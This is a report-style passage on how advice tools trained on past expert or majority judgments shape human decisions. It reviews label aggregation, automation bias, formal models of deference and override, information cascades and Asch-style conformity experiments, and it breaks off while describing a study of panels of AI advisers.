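# How Decision-Support Systems Trained on Past Consensus Affect Human Moral and Professional Judgment

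## How advice tools are built from past judgments, and the terms used to study them

A decision-support system is software that advises a person about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors use such systems to read scans, some judges use them to look up how courts ruled in similar cases, and some universities use them to score applicants. Members of the public ask chatbots all kinds of questions, including moral ones. To build many of these tools, developers gathered what specialists, officials or majorities had concluded in earlier cases and fitted a statistical model to reproduce those conclusions. The resulting advice condenses past human judgment, and people who receive it may become less willing to depart from the usual answer, even when that answer is wrong. Whether that happens, and how much harm it does, depends partly on what the developers trained the tool to reproduce.

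### From past verdicts to advice

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the process for software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow images, a step in diagnosing the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Developers collect the images and give each one a label, which is the answer the model should give. The label may be one specialist's opinion or the majority vote of several. In other fields, it is often the recorded decision that somebody made at the time. The developers then fit the model, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and test it on labelled cases they held back. Finally, the tool shows the next decision-maker its output on a new case, usually as one answer.

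A consensus-trained system is an advice tool whose target answers are past human judgments. Each of these answers, called a label, may come from one person or a bare majority, so "consensus" is a loose term. Developers use such labels because organisations have many of them, and because a model of past judges can be more accurate than the judges it imitates. But *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) warns that historical decisions in high-stakes settings, such as whether a child is at risk of maltreatment, are often mistaken.

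Suppose that ten experts have considered the same patient. Seven said "treat" and three did not. The three can disappear at either of two points. If the developers take a majority vote, the case enters the training data as "treat", exactly as it would have if all ten had agreed, and the model scores best on it by giving "treat" a probability of 1. If the developers keep all ten verdicts, the arithmetic changes. The usual training penalty for a stated probability *p* of "treat" is then

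−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest at *p* = 0.7. The split survives inside the model. Many interfaces, however, show only the more probable answer, so the doctor reads "treat" in both cases. Gitau's own example is closer still: a model gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being something else, and the pathologist sees "plasma cell". Even where the tool does display 0.7, the number describes the experts. It estimates how often people like them would choose treatment, which is a different quantity from the chance that treatment will help.

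A majority label is a weaker guide to what another expert would say when the original experts disagreed. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently and compared the majority label with the readings of three other radiologists. The new readers matched the majority about 95% of the time when the first five had been unanimous, but only about 63% of the time when they had split three to two. This is roughly what one would expect if the new readers were drawn from the same pool as the first five. By the same reasoning, an eleventh expert would say "treat" to the patient above about seven times in ten. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) call the result of majority voting an "illusion of certainty". They found that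 scoring medical image models against the fractional labels often changed which model came out best.

Reducing moral and social judgments to a single label loses at least as much information. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied about 20,000 online posts, each of which three crowd workers had marked as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A model trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the unanimous test posts and 58% of the disputed ones. On posts where the workers had split between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence when it missed the majority label was 0.710, compared with 0.495 for a model with a separate output for each worker. The second model was less accurate on disputed posts, however, so keeping the workers' labels separate also has a drawback. With only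 three workers per post, some of the splits may also come from carelessness. But most pairs of workers who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words as their reason, which looks more like disagreement about what counts as hate speech.

### Outcomes as the target, and chatbots

An outcome-trained system predicts a later event instead of what people decided. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its theory with a model that helps people predict whether a defendant will be rearrested. The labels in that example record what defendants did afterwards (or at least what the police recorded), whereas the labels for the chest X-rays record what radiologists thought. An outcome-trained tool can therefore contradict every past expert and turn out to be right, but when a consensus-trained tool contradicts the experts who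 supplied its labels, its developers' own test counts that as a mistake.

Sometimes the same images could serve either purpose. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a model that predicts from knee X-rays how much pain patients report, even though radiologists had already graded those X-rays for severity. *Assessing Pain Research*, which appears to describe the same model, says its predictions of reported pain were 61% better than traditional measures. Reported pain is not a later event, so the example doesn't fully fit the definition, but it shows how much information a tool can miss when it learns only the specialists' grades.

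Outcome training does not fully remove past judgment. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have been rearrested if released, so the case has no outcome label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that human decisions often determine whether the true outcome is observed, and that the predictions of a model fitted to the observed cases are valid for a narrower group of cases than its users suppose. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of patients after cardiac arrest, fills this gap by using experts' guesses about what would have happened as labels for the uncertain cases. The resulting tool is outcome-trained for some patients and consensus-trained for others.

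The two kinds of tool also tend to give different kinds of advice. A prediction estimates something about a case, such as a 30% chance of rearrest. A recommendation names an action, such as release. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. A model of past release decisions produces a recommendation directly, with the earlier judges' tolerance for risk built in but not shown.

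Chatbots fall between the two types. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists text from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training material. The company then trained the model further, aiming for the values in a written constitution, and it also employs crowd workers for what it calls "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, including preference data. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes how developers typically use such preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers pool the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

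The seven-to-three problem also arises at this stage. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that a comparison records neither the rater's reason nor the strength of the preference, and that averaging erases conflicting preferences. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), training on pooled labels rewards a decisive answer as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed. A chatbot is a less pure example of a tool built from past judgments than the X-ray reader, because its training text includes records of what happened, such as trial results, alongside opinion, and its raters mostly compared answers instead of deciding cases. Experiments with chatbots are therefore indirect evidence about tools built on expert verdicts.

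*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes several medical models trained using scores from an AI judge, which puts them a step further from clinicians' own judgments. None of the studies it covers ran a prospective comparison that isolated the effect of replacing clinicians' labels with an AI judge's and used clinical measures independent of that judge.

### Overrides, automation bias and conformity

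An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. A warranted departure is an override that the facts of the case justify. If the patient in the example has a drug allergy that the tool could not record, and the doctor withholds the drug for that reason, the departure is warranted no matter how many experts said "treat". Institutions can count overrides from their logs, but someone has to establish the facts separately to count the warranted ones.

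Automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", according to a definition by Mosier and colleagues quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*. It covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the tool did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) adds that the person already has information contradicting the advice. Without that condition, the term would also cover people who had no way to detect the fault and so may not be biased.

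*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both errors, using drug-safety alerts rather than a model of past prescribers. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without the software, evidently because they took the absence of an alert to mean the prescription was safe.

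Conformity is a broader idea that means moving one's answer towards that of others, which isn't necessarily a mistake. It is informational when the others seem likely to be right, and normative when the aim is to avoid disapproval. A doctor who leans against treatment, sees the tool recommend it, and concludes that other specialists probably noticed something the doctor missed is conforming for informational reasons, perhaps sensibly. A doctor who changes the answer because the head of department reads the override log is conforming for normative reasons. Software cannot disapprove of anybody, so normative pressure has to come from the people around it. Both doctors make the same entry in the record, so researchers usually need an experiment that varies who will see the decision to tell them apart.

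For numerical answers, researchers measure the movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice. A doctor who first puts a patient's risk at 40%, sees the tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first answer. For choices between fixed options, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the tool's.

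Both measures require a first answer, given before the advice appears. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, 20 of which used this order. The order is good for measurement, but it makes people think before they see the advice, which many workplace tools do not. A weight of 0.5 also does not show whether the doctor was right to change the estimate. If the true risk was 60%, the doctor moved too little, and if it was 30%, the doctor moved in the wrong direction.

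### When following advice is a mistake

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for how people followed or rejected advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model not trained on car appraisers' verdicts for the experiment. Three automotive experts set the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

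| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Good use of advice: 54.2% of decisions | Unwarranted override (under-reliance): 20.8% |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: 15.3% | Warranted departure: 9.7% |

Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions, and fewer than a third of those overrides were warranted. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. They answered correctly 63.9% of the time, but would have reached 75% by following every recommendation. Encouraging them to override more often would probably have lowered their accuracy, unless it also helped them choose which advice to reject. We therefore cannot infer harm from a low override rate alone, or sound judgment from a high one.

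The table grades each decision by its outcome, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues is unfair to the decision-maker. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the lender follows identical advice on both, but one repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome makes following the advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. The paper prefers to grade a decision by whether the person had reason to expect the tool to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a tool that is right 99.999% of the time, and doing so is not an error of judgment even on the rare occasion when the tool fails. The paper acknowledges that a person who defers based only on the tool's track record can never do better than the tool. To have good reason to depart from its advice, they need information about the particular case. Guo and colleagues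 therefore distinguish between the loss from following advice too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

They also count reliance only where the person and the tool would have given different answers. A doctor who would have said "treat" anyway has not relied on the tool. The car buyers gave no first answer, so an unknown part of the 54.2% is coincidence. When people do give a first answer, the clearest sign of harm is someone changing a right answer after seeing wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term over-reliance only for that case.

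Consensus-trained systems also make it difficult to define "right". If researchers grade decisions against the same kind of majority label that trained the tool, they will record a doctor who sides with the three experts against the seven as having rejected right advice, even if the patient's later course shows that she was correct. Similarly, Gitau points out that a tool's 94% accuracy against such labels does not mean that its output matches clinical reality 94% of the time. To count the doctor's decision as a warranted departure, researchers need evidence from outside the consensus, such as a biopsy, a follow-up examination or an error that they planted themselves.

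## Formal models of when to follow such advice and when to depart from it

To use advice well, a person needs some idea of when it is likely to be better than their own judgment. Psychologists and economists have built formal models of this problem since the 1950s. The oldest results favour following the advice, even when a tool was trained only on the past decisions of the people it advises.

### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

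*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula that weighted the 11 scores to reproduce that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to choose the weights, so each formula was a small consensus-trained system with one expert supplying all the labels.

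When Goldberg compared ratings and formulas with the diagnoses, 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists, where 1 would be perfect. In a harder test, Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. There, 72% of the formulas were still more accurate.

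His explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or bored psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, and random variation of this kind can only weaken the link between ratings and diagnoses. A formula gives the same answer every time. It also loses something, because a weighted sum cannot reproduce any valid reasoning that depends on more complicated patterns. Goldberg wrote the balance between the two as

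model's advantage = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

R_s measures how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the judge's ratings, and R_e measures how closely a weighted sum can predict the diagnosis. G is the correlation between the outputs of those two sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and of the diagnoses that the sums leave unexplained, so it captures the judge's more complicated insights. With Goldberg's averages, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072 and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046, so the psychologists lost more through inconsistency than they gained from insight that the formulas missed.

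The advantage disappeared when Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings. The panel's average rating had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a model of the panel had 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random variation, so the model had little left to remove. A hospital that could afford a large panel for every case would have done slightly better with the panel than with software imitating it.

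Neither method removes errors that the judges share. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about a piece of information, a model of them will also give it the wrong weight. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by Dawes, describes a study by Hillel Einhorn that shows how serious this can be. Expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the coded features did predict survival. A consensus-trained system that learned the ratings would probably have been consistent but of little use, whereas an outcome-trained system could have made good use of the doctors' observations.

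Robyn Dawes found the same advantage for models of judges in a 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, and explained it much as Goldberg did. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he withdrew the explanation, writing "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to build formulas that counted each factor in the right direction but weighted it at random. If models of judges succeed because they capture the judges' expertise, they should beat these random formulas. The table gives the average correlations with the true answer that Dawes reported for four of his examples. The last column gives the correlations for a formula trained on outcomes and tested on new cases.

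| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Outcome-trained formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, predicted by the Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

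The committee's figure of 0.19 rests on only 23 students, but the models of the judges did not beat equal weights in any row, and equal weights require no past decisions. People contributed something important by choosing the factors and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Their judgments about how much each factor mattered added little. So these studies give a person good reason to defer to a consistent rule, but much less reason to think that past decisions contain wisdom the person lacks.

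Goldberg's account assumes that the judge's lapses are unrelated to the facts of the case, and that a weighted sum captures most of what the judge does well. It would be weakened if experts were regularly more accurate than their own models. Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to say which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and the officers were right about 74% of the firms, while their models were right about 72%. But when Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting for some very skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers.

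### The broken leg

The psychologists in Goldberg's study had no information beyond the 11 scores. Most professionals know things that a tool does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. In it, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a statistical table gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the table and put the chance near zero.

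Meehl is nevertheless famous for arguing that statistical rules usually predict better than experts. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports two later reviews that support him. In one, of 136 predictions, the rules were clearly better in 46% of comparisons, roughly level with the experts in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. In the other, of 48 predictions, 52% of comparisons favoured the rules and 10% favoured the experts.

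Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition once we score predictions on average. Suppose that 30% of the prisoners whose files contain identical entries commit another crime after release. Under the usual scoring rules for probabilities, predicting 30% for each of them gives the best average score. An expert who sees only those entries cannot tell the prisoners apart, and trying to do so will lower the expert's average score. A rule estimated from enough similar past cases will come close to 30%, so the expert can at best match it.

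The argument assumes that the expert and the rule have the same data, but in the broken-leg case the expert has information that the rule lacks. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, but added that we can check how often they are right when they say "this one is different", and that we should ignore them if their record is worse than the table's. When there are only two options, every override either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one with a wrong one. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overrides help only when the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases people override. The car buyers in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues failed this test, since fewer than a third of their overrides were warranted.

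Even if a tool is right 90% of the time, professionals can be right to override it in every broken-leg case, where they know a decisive fact that the tool doesn't take into account, because such cases are few and unusual. The danger is that people may identify far too many cases as exceptions. If professionals recorded the fact behind each override and the overrides still turned out wrong more often than right, that would count against giving them discretion in that kind of case. A high success rate would count against requiring them to always follow the tool.

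Meehl's argument also holds only if the future resembles the past. Recht notes that some medical risk scores lose their accuracy within years but stay unchanged for decades. He also objects to treating the average as the final test, because a doctor or judge may consider benefits to the individual that nobody scores. For a consensus-trained system, the same mathematics shows only that it will be hard to predict experts' verdicts better than the tool does.

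### When being wrong against the advice costs more

In the models described so far, people follow advice only because it is informative. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) adds that people may also follow it because they fear being wrong after going against a recommendation. This report calls that fear recommendation dependence.

The model has a designer, who builds the tool, and a decision-maker, who chooses between a safe and a risky action. For a bail judge, jailing the defendant is safe and release is risky. The outcome is bad if the defendant, once released, would commit a crime or fail to appear in court, and good otherwise. Some facts about the case are available to both the judge and the tool. The judge also has private information, such as the defendant's answers in court, and the tool has information from past cases that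 the judge lacks. The tool recommends one of the two actions, and the judge combines the recommendation with everything else the judge knows before acting.

Two mistakes are possible. Jailing a defendant who would have behaved well costs c_I, and releasing one who goes on to do harm costs c_II. These are the costs that matter to the designer. The judge bears the same costs plus a personal penalty for any mistake made against the recommendation, Δ_I or Δ_II:

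| | Outcome would be good | Outcome would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | c_I, plus Δ_I if the tool recommended the risky action | 0 |
| Risky action | 0 | c_II, plus Δ_II if the tool recommended the safe action |

Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome, after taking the recommendation into account. Without penalties, the risky action has an expected cost of *p*·c_II and the safe action (1 − *p*)·c_I. The two are equal when *p* = c_I ÷ (c_I + c_II), so the judge should take the risky action at or below that threshold and the safe action above it. The penalties move the threshold:

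- after a safe recommendation, it is c_I ÷ (c_I + c_II + Δ_II);
- after a risky recommendation, it is (c_I + Δ_I) ÷ (c_I + c_II + Δ_I).

Suppose that c_I = 1, c_II = 3 and Δ_II = 2. The proper threshold is 1/4, but a recommendation to jail lowers it to 1/6. Suppose also that a judge has heard the recommendation, weighed it correctly and put the risk at 20%. Release is the better decision, because its expected cost is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, while that of jail is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But the judge's personal expected cost of release is 0.2 × (3 + 2) = 1.0, so the judge jails the defendant.

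This wastes what the judge knows. For example, the judge might learn in court that the defendant has found a steady job, which lowers the risk from 35% to 20%. That fact should change the decision, but the judge still follows the recommendation to detain. The same happens whenever private information brings the risk to somewhere between 1/6 and 1/4. As the penalty grows, the threshold falls towards zero, until the judge releases defendants against the recommendation only when certain that they will behave well. The judge would then still act on a fact as decisive as the broken leg but would ignore many smaller ones.

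Advice can do more harm than good. If the recommendation to jail contained no information, a judge who put the risk at 20% beforehand would still put it at 20% afterwards, but would switch from release to jail because of the penalty. This could not happen without the penalty, because a judge who understood the recommendation would disregard it.

The harm from recommendation dependence varies with the quality of the advice. In the paper's simplest example, the person and the tool each hold one equally useful clue, and the outcome depends on the two together. With c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, a person deciding alone would lose 0.375 per case on average. Advice with no penalty reduces the loss to 0.188. A penalty of Δ_II = 2 raises it to 0.191, and an unlimited penalty would raise it only to 0.219. The advice is informative enough here that following it too closely loses only a small part of the benefit.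 McLaughlin and Spiess prove that recommendation dependence can never improve decisions in their basic model, but the size of the harm has to be measured in each setting.

They suggest two sources for the penalty. One is institutional, since a doctor who causes harm after going against a recommendation may find it harder to defend against a malpractice claim. Such penalties are probably lopsided, because releasing someone who commits a crime causes an outcry, while nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. The other source is psychological. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point and feel losses from that point λ times as strongly as gains, then Δ_I = (λ − 1)·c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1)·c_II. Both penalties then occur together, in proportion to the costs. In the example above, Δ_II = 2 would imply that Δ_I = 2/3, and a recommendation to release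 would raise the threshold from 1/4 to about 36%.

Researchers can test this difference. If the penalty comes from the institution, it should shrink when nobody will review the decision. If it comes from loss aversion, it should remain even when the decision is private, and it should push people towards risky recommendations as well as safe ones. Both versions would lose support if people with the same beliefs about a case made the same choice whatever the tool recommended, but people's beliefs are hard to establish. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Alex Albright's research on Kentucky bail records as evidence that recommendations change how judges weigh risk.

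The basic model makes two other assumptions that matter in practice. The first is that the penalty applies only to mistakes, so people who are certain that a recommendation is wrong will depart from it. If an institution punished every departure, and the punishment exceeded c_I, people would follow a recommendation to play safe even when they knew it was wrong. The second assumption is that the decision-maker and the designer agree about c_I and c_II. If a judge cares too little about jailing harmless people, pressure to follow a tool's recommendations to release could improve the judge's decisions. In that case the loss of private information may be worth accepting.

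### The case for withholding advice

If a recommendation distorts decisions, a designer can give it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, for small penalties and under some technical conditions, the designer should raise the threshold for giving whichever recommendation people are too reluctant to override. If judges are afraid to overrule a recommendation of jail, for example, the tool should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise have recommended jail. The best recommendation then differs from the decision the tool would make if it acted alone.

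They also consider a tool that sometimes answers "don't know". Its advantage over a tool that must always choose is that the judge learns from this answer that the risk is in the middle range and, if the answer carries no penalty, is free to use private information. With this third answer available, the designer can always give advice that does at least as well as both the tool alone and the person alone.

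A more surprising result concerns tools that show a risk score, which people may read as a recommendation. In another of the paper's examples, the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, so a score above 50% implies the safe action. The true risk is the average of the tool's clue and the person's private clue. Suppose a mistaken risky action against the score brings an extra penalty of twice the ordinary loss from a mistake. When the score is 49%, the person takes the risky action in 52% of cases, depending on the private clue. When the score is 51%, the person never takes it, although it would be the better choice in 48% of cases. A two-point difference in the score, which gives almost no information about the case, makes the person stop using their own information.

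Hiding scores close to 50% would solve this problem with little loss, because those scores are barely informative and the person would go back to relying on the private clue. For decision-makers without recommendation dependence, hiding the score could only make decisions worse. The argument therefore holds only if the penalty exists and disappears when no score is shown. A hospital where managers treat a blank screen as a sign that doctors should order the test would not get the benefit. A trial could test this by comparing borderline decisions with and without a visible score, as long as it also collected evidence about which decisions were right.

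### Information cascades and copied decisions

In the models above, the tool's information is separate from the person's. But the people whose decisions went into a consensus-trained system may have been copying one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how sensible people can all come to ignore their own information. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

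A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), illustrates the model with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose they are doctors deciding in turn whether to use a new treatment, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each doctor has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier doctors decided but not their clues.

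Ann follows her own clue. If it is favourable, she uses the treatment, and Bob can infer what her clue was. If Bob's clue is also favourable, he uses the treatment. If his is unfavourable, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin to decide. If Bob uses the treatment too, Carol can infer that Ann's clue was favourable and Bob's probably was, which makes the treatment about 75% likely to be good. If Carol's own clue is unfavourable, that likelihood falls to 57%, which is still more than half, so she uses the treatment whether or not her own clue is favourable.

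Carol is now in an information cascade, meaning that her decision no longer depends on her private information. A fourth doctor learns nothing from watching her, and so faces the same choice and makes it the same way, as does everyone after that. If each clue is right 70% of the time, the chance that a cascade has begun is 79% after two doctors and nearly 100% after ten. About 75% of cascades settle on the right answer, so a doctor who joins after a thousand others does hardly better than one who acts alone and is right 70% of the time. If eleven doctors had instead written down their clues independently, the majority would have been right 92% of the time.

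Each doctor in the sequence has behaved reasonably, but later doctors are harmed because they never learn what the earlier ones knew. The survey gives a medical example from outside the model, in which patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

Suppose a developer trains a tool on the records of ten doctors in a cascade, all of whom used the treatment. Because the ten labels are identical, the tool will display something close to certainty. That is an accurate forecast of what an eleventh doctor in the queue would do, but it greatly overstates the evidence that the treatment is good. If the ten decisions had been independent, each would have multiplied the odds that the treatment is good by 7/3, giving odds of about 4,800 to 1, or a probability of 99.98%. But only the first two decisions contained any information, so the correct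 probability is still 75%, or odds of about 3 to 1.

The mistake matters most to someone with good reason to depart from the advice. Suppose the eleventh doctor has an unusually strong clue against the treatment, one that is right 95% of the time. Its odds of 19 to 1 easily outweigh the advice's actual odds of 3 to 1, so she should not use the treatment. If she believes that the tool's advice represents ten independent opinions, she gives it odds of 4,800 to 1 and follows it. She does this without any penalty or fear of blame, because she has weighed the evidence correctly given a false belief about where it came from.

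This problem depends on how developers collected the labels. The five radiologists who labelled the chest X-rays in the study by Elangovan and colleagues worked independently, so their agreement was real evidence, although they could still share training and mistakes. Agreement in case records is more doubtful, since a doctor may have read a colleague's opinion before writing one. If the tool is then trained on decisions doctors made with its help, it adds to the copying. The lock-in model in a later section starts from this effect.

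The simple cascade model assumes that people reason correctly about one another, have equally good clues and choose between only two actions. If people trusted their own clues more than the theory recommends, their choices would reveal more information to those who follow, and cascades would start later or not at all. It would count against the model if decisions late in a sequence still varied with private information of ordinary quality, or if conformity survived new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile because they rest on little information. In the example, one published result against the treatment, no more reliable than a single doctor's clue, would reduce the 75% to 57%, and the next doctor with an unfavourable clue would refuse to use the treatment. Conformity that people maintain by punishing dissent is less fragile, so if doctors kept following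 a tool after learning of evidence that should have changed their minds, fear of the consequences would be a more likely explanation than a cascade.

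## Laboratory experiments on conformity and advice-taking

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch measured how often people go along with a unanimous group when they can see its answer is wrong. His results are the usual baseline for research on conformity. Later experimenters replaced the group with algorithms and set harder questions, on which following the advice is often sensible.

### Asch's lines and the effect of one dissenter

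*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine male college students said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a standard line. All but one of them were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials they agreed on a wrong answer, and the remaining student, who sat near the end, had to join them or contradict them in public. People who compared the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students Asch tested under it accepted the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while some went along nearly every time.

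Increasing the majority beyond three had little effect. Students made errors on 3.6% of trials against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three and 31.2% against fifteen. Unanimity mattered much more. If one other person answered truthfully, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual rate. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter chose a line that was further from the correct length than the majority's choice. He gave the students no useful information about the lines, so he probably helped by showing them that they could disagree. When a truthful partner joined the majority after six trials, the students soon made about as many errors as those who had never had a partner.

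Some of the students who had yielded said in interviews afterwards that they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", which is informational conformity. Others took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect they had to hide, which is closer to normative conformity.

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, and 25% in the strictest replications. Conformity in the American experiments had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries with more collectivist values. If people conform mainly to avoid disapproval, they should conform less when the majority won't hear their answer. The pooled results showed no significant difference, but only 14 of the experiments kept the answer private, so the test was weak. *The power of social influence*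 (Franzen and Mader, 2023) found an error rate of 33% in Switzerland, and 38% conformity on political opinions. Other researchers have used Asch's format for moral dilemmas, which the next section covers.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often people will accept wrong advice from software. Asch's students could see the right answer but had to contradict a roomful of people to give it. A doctor working alone who consults a tool about an unclear scan is under less social pressure, but has better reason to think the advice may be right.

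### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to disagree about how people treat advice from algorithms. The first, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), named the reluctance to rely on them. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or of a person. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it do better than the person. The paper attributes this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

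By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. In six experiments, members of the public made numerical estimates about an image and forecasts about the popularity of songs and about romantic attraction.

The findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Logg and colleagues point out in a footnote that the earlier paper was about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although others have cited it as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues also found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another adviser's. It was weaker, too, among professionals who made forecasts regularly, who relied on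 the algorithm less than the public did and were less accurate as a result. The evidence for algorithm appreciation is therefore weakest when experienced professionals choose between a tool's recommendation and their own judgment, as they do when deciding whether to override it.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. *In Praise of Computation* found that people divided about equally between a human decision-maker and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that task difficulty and people's knowledge of AI affect whether they trust a tool too little or too much. It also cites evidence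 that people rely on a system more, and make more errors, if they see its strengths before its weaknesses.

If people become averse to a tool when they see it fail, they may seldom become averse to one trained on consensus. Such a tool usually agrees with the colleagues a user might ask for a second opinion, so the user may never discover mistakes that the whole profession shares.

### Panels of AI advisers

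Asch varied the number of people who agreed with one another. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) varied the number of AI advisers. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each of them 50 cases of one of three kinds. Some participants judged from a profile whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, some judged whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, and some judged whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read the advice and then gave a final answer. In the main experiment, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five AI advisers.

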